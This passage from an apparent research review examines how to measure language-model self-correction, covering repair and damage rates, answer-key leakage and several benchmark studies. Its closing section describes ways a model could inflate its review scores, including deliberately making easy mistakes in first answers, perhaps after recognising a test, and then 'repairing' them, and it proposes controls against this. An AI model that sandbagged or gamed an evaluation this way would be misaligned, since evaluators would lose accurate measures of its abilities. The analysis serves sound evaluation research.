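The model had 770 + 30 right answers before the review and has 770 + 60 after it. The 770 cancel out, which leaves:

change in accuracy = share that went from wrong to right − share that went from right to wrong

Here that is 6% − 3%, so accuracy rises by 3 percentage points, from 80% to 83%.

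The 140 answers that stayed wrong don't affect the change, but they include two kinds of failure. The model overlooked the fault in 100 of them. In the other 40, it correctly flagged the fault but then either gave a different wrong answer or, like the small models in Wu and colleagues' experiment, repeated the mistake.

### Repair and damage rates

The repair rate measures what happens after a correct flag, and the damage rate measures the harm to right answers:

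repair rate = faulty answers flagged and corrected / faulty answers flagged = 60 / 100 = 60%

damage rate = right answers that became wrong / all right answers = 30 / 800 = 3.75%

Many studies ask for a new answer without recording a flag. The tester can then calculate only the share of all wrong answers that the model repaired, which equals the detection rate multiplied by the repair rate. In the example it is 50% × 60%, or 30%.

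The effect on accuracy also depends on how many answers were right to begin with. If a is the accuracy of the first answers, d the detection rate, r the repair rate and h the damage rate, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × d × r − a × h

Suppose another model has the same three rates but starts at 95% accuracy. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are wrong and 950 are right. The model repairs 15 of the wrong answers and damages about 36 of the right ones, so its accuracy falls by about 2 points. With these rates, the review leaves accuracy unchanged when the starting accuracy is dr / (dr + h), or about 89%. A review can therefore help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones even if the model reviews both equally well, so testers should report the rates as well as the net change.

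### Answering afresh with equal computation

A second answer can be better than the first by luck alone. To control for this, the tester has the model answer the same questions again without seeing its first answers. In Ni's experiment, Qwen3.5 27B fixed more of its errors by starting again than by reviewing its reasoning.

The fresh attempt should also use as much computation as the review. A common procedure has the model answer, criticise its answer and then answer again, which takes three requests. With three requests, the model could instead write three independent answers and submit the most common one, a method known as self-consistency. Requests differ in length, so matching the number of tokens is fairer still.

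Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed how much this control can matter. They tested multi-agent debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 answered grade-school maths problems and then revised their answers after reading each other's. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

| Answers generated per problem | Debate | Most common of separate answers |
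|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Debate beat a single answer by more than 6 points, but it did worse than a simple vote among the same number of answers. The same comparison applies to self-review by one model, although debate is a different method. For tasks such as essays, where answers can't be counted as votes, the model can write several versions and a separate ranking method can pick one.

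The prompt for the first answer must also state the same requirements as the prompt for the review. Self-Refine, an earlier method, seemed to work well on the task of writing a text containing 20 to 30 given words. When Huang and colleagues reran it on GPT-3.5, self-correction raised the share of words included from 53.0% to 61.1%. But the original prompt had not clearly asked for all the words, while the review prompt asked the model to look for missing ones. After the researchers made the first prompt ask clearly for every word, the first answers included 81.8% of the words, and self-correction lowered the figure to 75.1%.

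### Keeping the answer key out of the review

The tester must also never tell the model which of its answers are wrong. A model that knows this doesn't have to find the wrong answers itself and won't damage the right ones. The tester can reveal this indirectly, for instance by asking the model to review only its wrong answers, or by no longer asking once an answer is right.

Some early studies did this and reported large gains. Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with and without the answer key. They used three sets of questions: GSM8K (grade-school maths), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require several facts). GPT-3.5 answered the full sets, and GPT-4 answered samples of 200 questions, or 100 for HotpotQA. Each model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. With the key, the process stopped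 as soon as the answer was right.

| Model and questions | First answer | Two rounds, with the key | One round, without the key | Two rounds, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
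| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

With the key, the damage rate is zero by design, so accuracy can't fall, and even guessing would raise it. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a model that guessed among the options it hadn't yet tried would correct half of its wrong answers in two rounds. That would have brought GPT-3.5 to about 88%, close to the 89.7% it achieved.

Without the answer key, none of the six results improved after two rounds. The net change also doesn't show how many answers the model altered. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 changed about a quarter of its answers, but its accuracy fell by only 1.2 points because the corrections nearly offset the new errors. In one problem, it correctly calculated that a man would spend $75 on yogurt, then said on review that it had made a mistake.

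The prompt probably contributed to the collapse on CommonSenseQA, because it told GPT-3.5 to "find problems with your answer". Huang and colleagues therefore tried three other prompts on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B Chat, including one that said the answer could be either correct or incorrect. Accuracy fell with every prompt. Llama lost more than 20 points each time, but GPT-4 Turbo lost only 0.5 to 3 points after two rounds, or one to six questions out of 200. For GPT-4 Turbo, the evidence that self-correction didn't help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

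### The conclusions of the 2024 survey

In their survey of self-correction, Kamoi and colleagues checked whether earlier studies had met conditions like these. They found that many had used the answer key during correction or had started from weak first answers. In one case the worked examples for the first answers contained wrong labels, while the correction prompts had proper instructions. They reached three main conclusions:

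- No major study had shown that models could correct themselves in general tasks when a prompt was the only help they had.
- Self-correction worked when reliable outside feedback was available, for example from running the code.
- It also worked after training on large amounts of correction data, often more than 100,000 examples.

They allowed an exception for tasks in which checking is much easier than answering. For instance, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can check each name with a separate question. In most other tasks, they identified feedback as the bottleneck, because models could usually improve an answer once given a reliable account of its faults.

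Kamoi and colleagues also distinguished two questions that papers often confuse. One is whether self-correction improves on the best first answers the model can give. The other is whether self-correction is worth using, which requires comparing its results with those of other methods that use a similar amount of computation. They found too few such comparisons to answer the second question.

### Judging a critique by its correction

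In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) used corrections to score critiques, or explanations of what is wrong with an answer. An earlier benchmark had scored only a critique's verdict on whether the answer was right. When the team had people examine critiques from that benchmark, about a third of those with a correct verdict were of low quality. The team therefore asked for a critique and a new answer together, and counted the critique as good if the new answer was right.

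A right answer doesn't prove that the critique was sound. Huang and colleagues give an example in which GPT-3.5 had to work out the cost of gift bags for a party. The host has invited 16 guests and needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't come. Each bag costs $2. The model allowed for the absent guests twice, by subtracting them and then multiplying by 0.75, and got $18. On review it reached the right answer, $24, but said its mistake was to state that the host needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, which is correct and given in the question. A model can also reach the right answer by ignoring the old solution and solving the problem again. Tang and colleagues tried to prevent this with their prompt and a later check.

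Each of six models reviewed its own solutions to five sets of maths problems and three sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly on science. Each then reviewed a fixed collection of other models' solutions, about half of which were right. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | First answers | After reviewing its own solutions | After reviewing other models' solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
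| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B Math | 67.6% | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% |

Every model except o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, became less accurate after reviewing its own solutions. Tang and colleagues report gains of 5 to 16 points when models reviewed other models' solutions, because they measure from the 50% of those solutions that were already right. These gains can't be compared with the changes in self-review, which are measured from each model's own accuracy.

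The first column is a better comparison because it shows how well each model does on the same questions when it answers them from scratch. Only Mistral Large and o1-mini did better when given another model's solution than without it. GPT-4o, for example, raised the accuracy of the solutions from 50% to 55.1%, but it scored 58.6% without seeing them.

The result for o1-mini is also less clear than it looks. More than half of its gains came from two sets of questions on which its first answers were unusually poor. On College Math it started at 20.1%, while the other models started at 40% or more. On ARC, a set of science questions, it started at 68.1%, against 87% to 94% for the others. The published rates for ARC imply these counts:

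| o1-mini's first answer on ARC | Right after the review | Wrong after the review |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 162 | 17 |
| Wrong | 68 | 16 |

The model corrected 81% of its wrong answers and made 9% of its right ones wrong. But its score after review was only 87.5%, about the same as the weakest other model's score before review, so a problem that had little to do with reasoning may have affected its first attempt. Without ARC and College Math, its average score would have fallen by almost 3 points, because it lost more than 20 points on each of the other two multiple-choice sets, although it gained 5 to 13 points on four sets of maths problems.

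### CorrectBench and the choice of starting point

A broader comparison gives more favourable results. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 self-correction methods using a new benchmark called CorrectBench. Some methods relied on the model alone, some used outside tools such as a search engine, and others required further training. The researchers took about 100 questions from each of seven existing test sets and averaged the results over several models. The table shows a selection of the results.

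| Method | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, no review | 86.5% | 80.0% | 18.6% | 75.1% |
| Step-by-step prompt, no review | 92.0% | 78.0% | 16.5% | 72.6% |
| RCI (one of the methods Huang and colleagues retested) | 87.0% | 76.3% | 20.0% | 74.9% |
| Self-Refine | 91.7% | 81.1% | 40.7% | 81.8% |
| Reflexion, without tools | 67.6% | 63.9% | 19.3% | 65.0% |
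| Reflexion, with tools | 89.9% | 82.2% | 26.9% | 81.4% |

Tie and colleagues conclude that self-correction can improve accuracy, especially on complex tasks. Their largest gains were on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with four options each. Guessing would score 25%, but the models scored only 18.6% before any correction. This suggests a problem with the first answers or their marking, such as replies in a format that the scoring program couldn't read. If so, part of the 22-point gain for Self-Refine came from fixing that problem.

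On GSM8K, Self-Refine scored 5 points higher than the ordinary prompt, but asking the model to reason step by step did just as well. The gain on MATH is stronger evidence, because Self-Refine beat both prompts by more than 6 points. However, Self-Refine also used more computation than either prompt, so a vote among several fresh answers would be a fairer comparison.

Reflexion is the clearest comparison in the study because the researchers ran it both with and without outside tools. Without tools, it lowered accuracy on five of six test sets by 10 to 19 points and left the sixth almost unchanged. With tools, it raised accuracy on all six. This agrees with Kamoi and colleagues' conclusion about outside feedback, so testers should report phase-two results separately when the model could search the web or run code.

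### Correction when the place of the error is known

If feedback is what limits correction, models should do much better once somebody else has found the fault. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested this on PaLM 2's step-by-step solutions to five kinds of puzzle. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution, except on one task where a program did most of the marking. Five models then tried to find the same steps. GPT-4 did best, but it succeeded only 53% of the time with its best prompt.

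To test correction, the researchers cut each of PaLM 2's faulty solutions just before the first wrong step and had the model continue from there. It often wrote the same wrong step again, so they generated up to eight versions of that step and used one that differed from the original. As a control, they repeated the procedure from a randomly chosen step. The table shows the shares of wrong answers corrected and right answers made wrong.

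| Task | Repaired, true place | Repaired, random place | Damaged, true place | Damaged, random place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 24% | 12% | 11% | 16% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 44% | 20% | 7% | 7% |
| Logical deduction | 37% | 22% | 11% | 13% |
| Arithmetic | 18% | 11% | 0% | 9% |
| Closing brackets | 18% | 5% | 7% | 16% |

Knowing where the error was made repairs about 1.7 to 3.5 times as common as starting from a random step. But on every task most wrong answers stayed wrong, so the title's claim that models "can correct" errors is true of only a minority of errors.

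The procedure also differs from a normal correction. PaLM 2 received only the correct steps before its mistake and wrote a new ending, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could have corrected the faulty step after reading it. The researchers also left a solution unchanged unless annotators had marked a faulty step in it, which protected right answers.

Tyen and colleagues point out that the benefit would still depend on the starting accuracy. At the rates for tracking objects, a model starting at 50% would rise to 68.6%, but one starting at 99% would fall to 92.8%. By the formula above, the break-even point is about 87%, though this is a rough figure because the damage rate comes from only 45 right answers, 3 of which became wrong.

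### Refinement with and without hints

RefineBench, the checklist benchmark by Lee and colleagues, tests the same idea on newer models and a wider range of work. Its 1,000 problems cover 11 fields, including law, the humanities and mathematics. An answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it satisfies every item on its checklist. The researchers tested 34 models and let each one revise its answer until the fifth turn.

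Unaided, models had to decide whether to keep revising and what to change. With guidance, they were told after each turn which checklist items their answer had failed. The table shows the share of answers that passed.

| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, unaided | Fifth turn, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
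| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 21.8% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |

The guided scores show that most large models can act on precise criticism. They don't measure self-review, because the hints told the model that its answer had a fault and where the fault was.

In a third version, the model received the whole checklist but had to work out which items its answer had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 29.5% to 70.7% after one revision and 75.8% by the fifth turn. Llama 3.1 70B rose from 4.7% to 48.2%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models had some ability to improve their answers but struggled to identify what needed fixing.

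However, the models hadn't seen the checklist when they wrote their first answers. Much of the rise could therefore come from learning the marking criteria, just as GPT-3.5 included more words once the prompt asked for all of them. Most of the checklists also drew on reference answers, so an item could reveal part of the solution. Giving a model the checklist in phase one would show how much of the gain depended on reviewing.

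Another experiment supports the researchers' conclusion more directly. When feedback could draw on only half of the checklist items, models fixed the faults it mentioned but still struggled with the rest. They evidently had trouble finding further faults even when the feedback showed that an answer needed work.

RefineBench and the experiment by Tyen and colleagues both suggest that finding the fault is the main obstacle, but they differ on how much of the problem it explains. In the experiment, PaLM 2 still failed on most answers after the researchers located its errors, while in RefineBench, large models from 2025 fixed nearly everything on the checklist. The newer models are much stronger, but they also received more informative hints, because a failed checklist item describes what is missing, not just where the error is.

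### How far the old verdict still holds

Reasoning models have become much better at finding errors. Von Recum and colleagues ran Tyen and colleagues' error-finding test on newer models. OpenAI's o3 found the first wrong step in 89% of the bracket problems, compared with 17% for GPT-4 given the same kind of simple prompt. On the other four tasks, o3 scored between 64% and 92%, and GPT-4 scored between 35% and 62%.

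Error-finding by o3 may be accurate enough to make correction worthwhile. Tyen and colleagues simulated error-finders of varying accuracy. On most tasks, once the finder was right about 60% to 70% of the time, the share of wrong answers that correction repaired was larger than the share of right answers it damaged. GPT-4 was below this range overall, while o3 reached or passed it on every task. But PaLM 2 wrote all the solutions, so o3 was looking for another model's errors. The solutions have also been public since 2023, and newer models may have seen them in training.

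Models still gained little in 2025 from reviewing their finished answers unaided. On RefineBench, nine of the 11 closed reasoning models improved by the fifth turn, but none by more than 2.6 points. Only one of the five closed models without built-in reasoning improved, by 0.1 points. Results varied by subject. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points in law and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, but neither gained much in mathematics.

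One likely reason is that reasoning models correct many of their mistakes before they give the first answer. DeepSeek-R1 often questioned and checked its work in the first turn. Afterwards its reasoning became about 70% shorter, and in one example it only confirmed that its solution was consistent. A phase-two test doesn't count the mistakes a model fixed during phase one, and the mistakes that remain are those its own checks missed. The small gains therefore don't mean that reasoning models can't correct themselves.

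Some tests found larger gains. Lee and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 improved by about 13 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, though that is only about four more correct answers out of 30. Kumaran and colleagues also measured a gain when Gemma reviewed its trivia answers. But in Saadat and Nemzer's test, asking "Are you sure?" lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 33 points.

The general claim that language models "cannot self-correct" is now too strong. Asking a 2025 model to review its answer unaided seldom raises accuracy by more than a few points, and can lower it sharply if the prompt makes the model doubt right answers. These results are weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, because the newest closed models in RefineBench, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are both from August 2025, and o3's results suggest that models can quickly get better at finding errors, the weakness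 that held older models back.

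## Reading the three scores together

Merging the scores for flags, explanations and corrections into one number, such as the model's accuracy after the review, would leave out a lot of information. When Gemma reviewed its trivia answers, for example, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. That is a net gain of 37 right answers per 1,000 questions, but it doesn't show how many wrong answers Gemma corrected or how many right answers it made wrong.

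### A count of 1,000 questions

At the rates that Kumaran and colleagues report, Gemma gets 755 of 1,000 questions right and 245 wrong. It flags about 78 of the wrong answers and 15 of the right ones. In the last prompt, Gemma is asked for the right answer, whichever verdict it gave. It changes 97% of the wrong answers it flagged and 27% of the wrong answers it confirmed. Between 28% and 40% of changes produce a right answer, depending on the group. The table applies each end of that range to all the changes.

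| Wrong answers | Number | Changed | Repaired, at 28% | Repaired, at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 78 | 76 | 21 | 30 |
| Confirmed | 167 | 45 | 13 | 18 |
| Total | 245 | 121 | 34 | 48 |

The net gain of 37 falls within this range of 34 to 48 repairs. The true number of repairs must be at least 37, because the net gain also subtracts the right answers that Gemma damaged. The significance test that Kumaran and colleagues used, McNemar's test, makes a closer estimate possible, because its result depends only on the number of repairs (b) and the number of damaged answers (c):

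χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

The reported value is 202.3 on 7,227 questions, and the net gain (repairs minus damaged answers, b − c) was about 267 answers. So b + c is about 352, and the model repaired roughly 310 answers and damaged roughly 43. That is about 43 repairs and 6 damaged answers per 1,000 questions.

Gemma's final answers include 37 more correct ones than its original answers, but this net gain doesn't show which errors it flagged. Gemma confirmed 45 of the 121 wrong answers that it then changed, so some repairs came without a flag. Depending on the success rates, these unflagged repairs account for between 30% and 46% of all repairs. Gemma neither flagged nor repaired about 150 of the 245 wrong answers. Someone who rechecked only the flagged answers would overlook 167 of the original 245 errors.

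A model's accuracy can rise more on a task where it is worse at flagging its wrong answers. Gemma gained 6.7 points on the neutral MNLI cases, more than on trivia, although its sensitivity (d') was only 0.53, compared with 1.67 on trivia. It flagged 45% of its right answers on the MNLI cases. The published rates imply that for every 1,000 of these cases, it corrected about 175 wrong answers and made about 108 right ones wrong. Judged by net gain alone, Gemma would seem to review its work better on MNLI than on trivia.

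### Different models with the same total

The three models in the next table are invented. Each starts with 755 right answers and 245 wrong ones, and each ends with 792 right.

| Model | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Repaired | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags well but seldom repairs | 200 | 15 | 40 | 3 |
| Repairs silently | 20 | 5 | 40 | 3 |
| Flags everything | 245 | 755 | 90 | 53 |

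The model that flags well is useful to a person who can fix the errors it finds. The model that corrects errors without flagging them improves its answers but flags almost none of those that are still wrong. The last model's flags contain no information about which answers are wrong, and its corrections turn 53 correct answers into wrong ones.

Real models can differ this much. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, had three models solve 500 grade-school maths problems each, then asked them about their wrong answers. Li used one prompt to ask whether a solution was correct, and a separate one to ask the model to verify the solution and correct any errors. GPT-3.5 flagged 137 of its 168 wrong answers (81.5%) and repaired 45 (26.8%). Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, flagged only 15 of its 148 (10.1%) but repaired 43 (29.1%). Haiku therefore repaired at least 28 answers that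 it had not flagged. Li doesn't report how often the models flagged right answers, so GPT-3.5 could resemble either the first invented model or the last.

Silent repairs aren't necessarily due to chance. Kumaran and colleagues used a classifier of Gemma's internal activations to predict which of its confirmed wrong answers the model would later change. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.556 for the model's visible signals. Gemma's activations therefore contained information about these changes that its yes/no verdicts didn't convey.

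A model that flags an error but fails to repair it may lack the necessary knowledge or fail to use it, two causes that Tsui tried to tell apart. Faulty explanations can also get in the way. When Li told each model where it had located the error, repairs fell from 45 to 26 for GPT-3.5 and from 43 to 19 for Haiku. Li writes in the abstract that such hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's repairs rose from 5 to 8 out of 30.

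In the critiques that Tang and colleagues had people check, a correct verdict did not indicate a good explanation. Of the critiques with a correct verdict, 68% were of high quality, compared with 78% of those with an incorrect verdict.

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) splits the correction score, with one measure for keeping right answers, one for fixing wrong ones and a third for the overall result. In its experiments, there was a trade-off between the first two when a prompt or worked examples changed how the model behaved. The overall result could stay the same while the model fixed more wrong answers and spoiled more right ones.

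Someone who will only use the final answers may still reasonably care about a single number, accuracy after the review, but they can't use it to identify which of those answers to distrust.

### Scoring every answer or only those that passed the previous step

As with explanations, a tester can divide the number of repairs by all the wrong answers or only by the flagged ones. Kumaran and colleagues' results for Gemma 3 27B and the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B show the difference. Gemma's ranges in the table come from the two success rates used above.

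| On trivia questions | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 32% | 50% |
| Flagged wrong answers repaired | 27–39% | 22% |
| All wrong answers repaired after a flag | 9–12% | 11% |
| All wrong answers repaired without a flag | 5–7% | 3% |
| All wrong answers repaired | 14–20% | 14% |

Qwen flagged many more of its errors than Gemma did, but Gemma repaired a larger share of those it flagged. These differences roughly cancel out, so each model flagged and repaired about a tenth of its errors. That figure alone doesn't show that Qwen's main weakness was repairing errors, while Gemma's was finding them.

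Scoring only the answers that passed the previous step helps locate the weak step, but it makes comparisons between models less fair. A model that flags only its most obvious mistakes will probably have a higher repair rate than one that also flags subtle mistakes, because obvious mistakes are easier to fix. The difficulty of the errors can greatly affect this rate. When Gemma changed the wrong answers that GPT-4o had planted, 83% to 89% of its changes were right, compared with about a third for its own errors. It had already answered most of those questions correctly in phase one, so it usually knew the right answer.

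Scoring over all wrong answers avoids that problem and shows how much the review achieved. It can't show why an error wasn't fixed, because an error that the model overlooked counts the same as one that it flagged but failed to fix. If the tester publishes the counts at each step, readers can calculate both rates. The counts should include errors that the model fixed without flagging, which are left out if the tester scores corrections only after a correct flag.

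### Why a better model can get a lower detection rate

Scores are also hard to compare between models, because each model reviews a different set of errors. Suppose a model makes 200 errors, of which 150 are careless slips and 50 are misunderstandings. It flags 80% of the slips and 20% of the misunderstandings, which is 130 errors, or 65%. Its successor makes only 20 slips but still has the 50 misunderstandings. If it flags each kind at the same rate as the first model, it catches 26 of 70 errors, or 37%. The successor's detection rate is much lower, although it is just as good at spotting either kind of error and leaves fewer errors undetected (44 instead of 70).

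This example is hypothetical. No study seems to have followed one model through successive versions while tracking both the kinds of error it made and how often it flagged each. But there is good evidence that stronger models' errors are harder to detect. In *Variation in Verification*, 15 models reviewed one another's answers and their own. Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers by the small Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3 32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the difference wasn't merely due to the stronger model's errors coming from harder problems.

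The researchers' explanation is that weak models contradict themselves, while strong models carry an early mistake through a consistent solution. A judge model did find fewer surface errors in the stronger models' solutions. *Mind the Gap* (2024) had earlier reported a similar pattern, in which review by a fixed model helped less as the answering model became more capable.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found that models with more accurate answers also tended to accept more of their own wrong answers when reviewing them. The study covered 37 open models and nine kinds of task, though this part of the analysis used only 21 of the models. Recent reasoning models gained little from self-review, perhaps because they already check their work while answering, as DeepSeek-R1 did on RefineBench. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from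 the Qwen3 models and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. This pattern fits the explanation, although phrase counts don't show whether the checks caught any errors.

Li proposes an "error depth hypothesis", under which stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. The study's evidence for this is weak. DeepSeek, the most accurate of the three models, repaired 5 of its 30 errors (16.7%), with a confidence interval of 6% to 35% that includes both weaker models' repair rates. The models also classified their own errors, and DeepSeek's percentages can't be based on all 30 errors, since no whole number out of 30 rounds to the reported 44%.

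### Making comparisons fairer

The most thorough remedy is to have every model review every model's answers. This invented example shows the share of wrong answers that two models flag:

| Reviewer | Errors made by model A | Errors made by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 50% |
| Model B | 70% | 30% |

B scores lower than A on self-review, 30% against 40%, partly because B's errors are harder to find. B catches far more of A's errors than A does, and the two models together catch a smaller share of B's errors than of A's. Each model also does worse on its own errors than the other model does, which suggests a blind spot for its own work. *Verification Mirage* applied a statistical version of this reasoning to its six models.

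Reviewing other models' answers can't replace self-review, because it misses most of the leniency Khullar and colleagues found. Running every pairing also takes a lot of compute, since 15 models make 225 pairings.

An easier remedy is to compare models only on questions that both got wrong. Their mistakes may still differ, since one model may have misread a question on which the other made an arithmetic error. This method also leaves few errors to compare when one of the models is strong.

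Testers can also report results by difficulty, measured by the share of models that solve each problem. In *Variation in Verification*, reviewers recognised right answers more reliably on easier problems, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how often they rejected wrong ones. Reviewers often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, so on hard problems they sometimes rejected a right answer because their own was wrong. Splitting results by difficulty should therefore make false-flag rates more comparable, but it may not help much with detection rates.

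Formulas that try to remove the effect of ability also have problems. Lu and colleagues propose "verifier gain", which is the accuracy of the answers a model accepts minus the accuracy of all its answers. At Kumaran and colleagues' rates, this comes to about 6 points for Gemma and 14 for Qwen, although the two models had almost the same sensitivity. Qwen's score is higher mainly because it had more wrong answers to filter out. The ratio of meta-d' to d' is meant to correct for ability directly, but Servajean and Servajean note that recent work disputes whether the ratio is independent of ability. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) adds that such measures depend on the format of the task and on how the tester asks for confidence.

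All these comparisons also require marking that is equally fair to every model. The third version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* corrected a scoring program whose errors had depended on the length of the answers. After the correction, the four models' measured accuracy rose by 2.7 to 13.3 points, and Mistral fell from first to third in the ranking of how much each model's confidence revealed about its accuracy.

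### How a model could raise its scores without knowing itself better

| Way to raise a score | Score that rises | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Flag every answer | Detection rate | False-flag rate and d' |
| Flag only the most obvious errors | Precision and repair rate after a flag | Detection rate, and repairs as a share of all wrong answers |
| Give explanations vague enough to fit many faults | Explanation score | Require the exact fault |
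| List every fault that an answer might have | Explanation score | Count the invented faults |
| Ignore the old answer and solve the problem again | Repair rate | A fresh attempt without the first answer |
| Leave easy mistakes in phase one | All three | Accuracy on the same questions in ordinary use |

The marking needs checking when explanations are vague. "The calculation doesn't follow from the information given" could describe hundreds of wrong maths answers. A tester could swap explanations between wrong answers and have the judge mark them again. If the judge still accepts many of them, either the explanations are too vague or the judge is too generous. No one seems to have tried this on self-review, but it would take little work.

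Easy mistakes in phase one can raise all three scores. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, then flags 30 of its 100 errors and repairs 15, ending with 915 right answers. Now suppose it also carelessly misses 100 questions it could have got right, then flags, explains and repairs all 100 of those errors. It has now flagged 130 of 200 errors, so its detection rate rises from 30% to 65%. The review adds 115 right answers instead of 15, but the final total is still 915. Comparing that total with the 900 the model gets in one careful attempt shows a gain of only 15 in both cases.

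No study seems to have caught a model making such mistakes on purpose. A tester can produce the same effect by accident, such as by switching reasoning off in phase one and on in phase two, or by using a poor prompt for the first answers. o1-mini's poor first answers on two of Tang and colleagues' test sets had a similar effect, whatever their cause.

A model that deliberately gave worse first answers would have to be expecting the review. Leaving phase two out of the phase-one prompt makes the review harder to anticipate, but a model that recognised the questions as a test might still guess that one was coming. The tester could put the same questions to the model among ordinary requests, with no review afterwards, and compare its accuracy there with its accuracy in phase one. If accuracy is clearly lower in phase one, some of the errors there are probably ones the model would not normally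 make.
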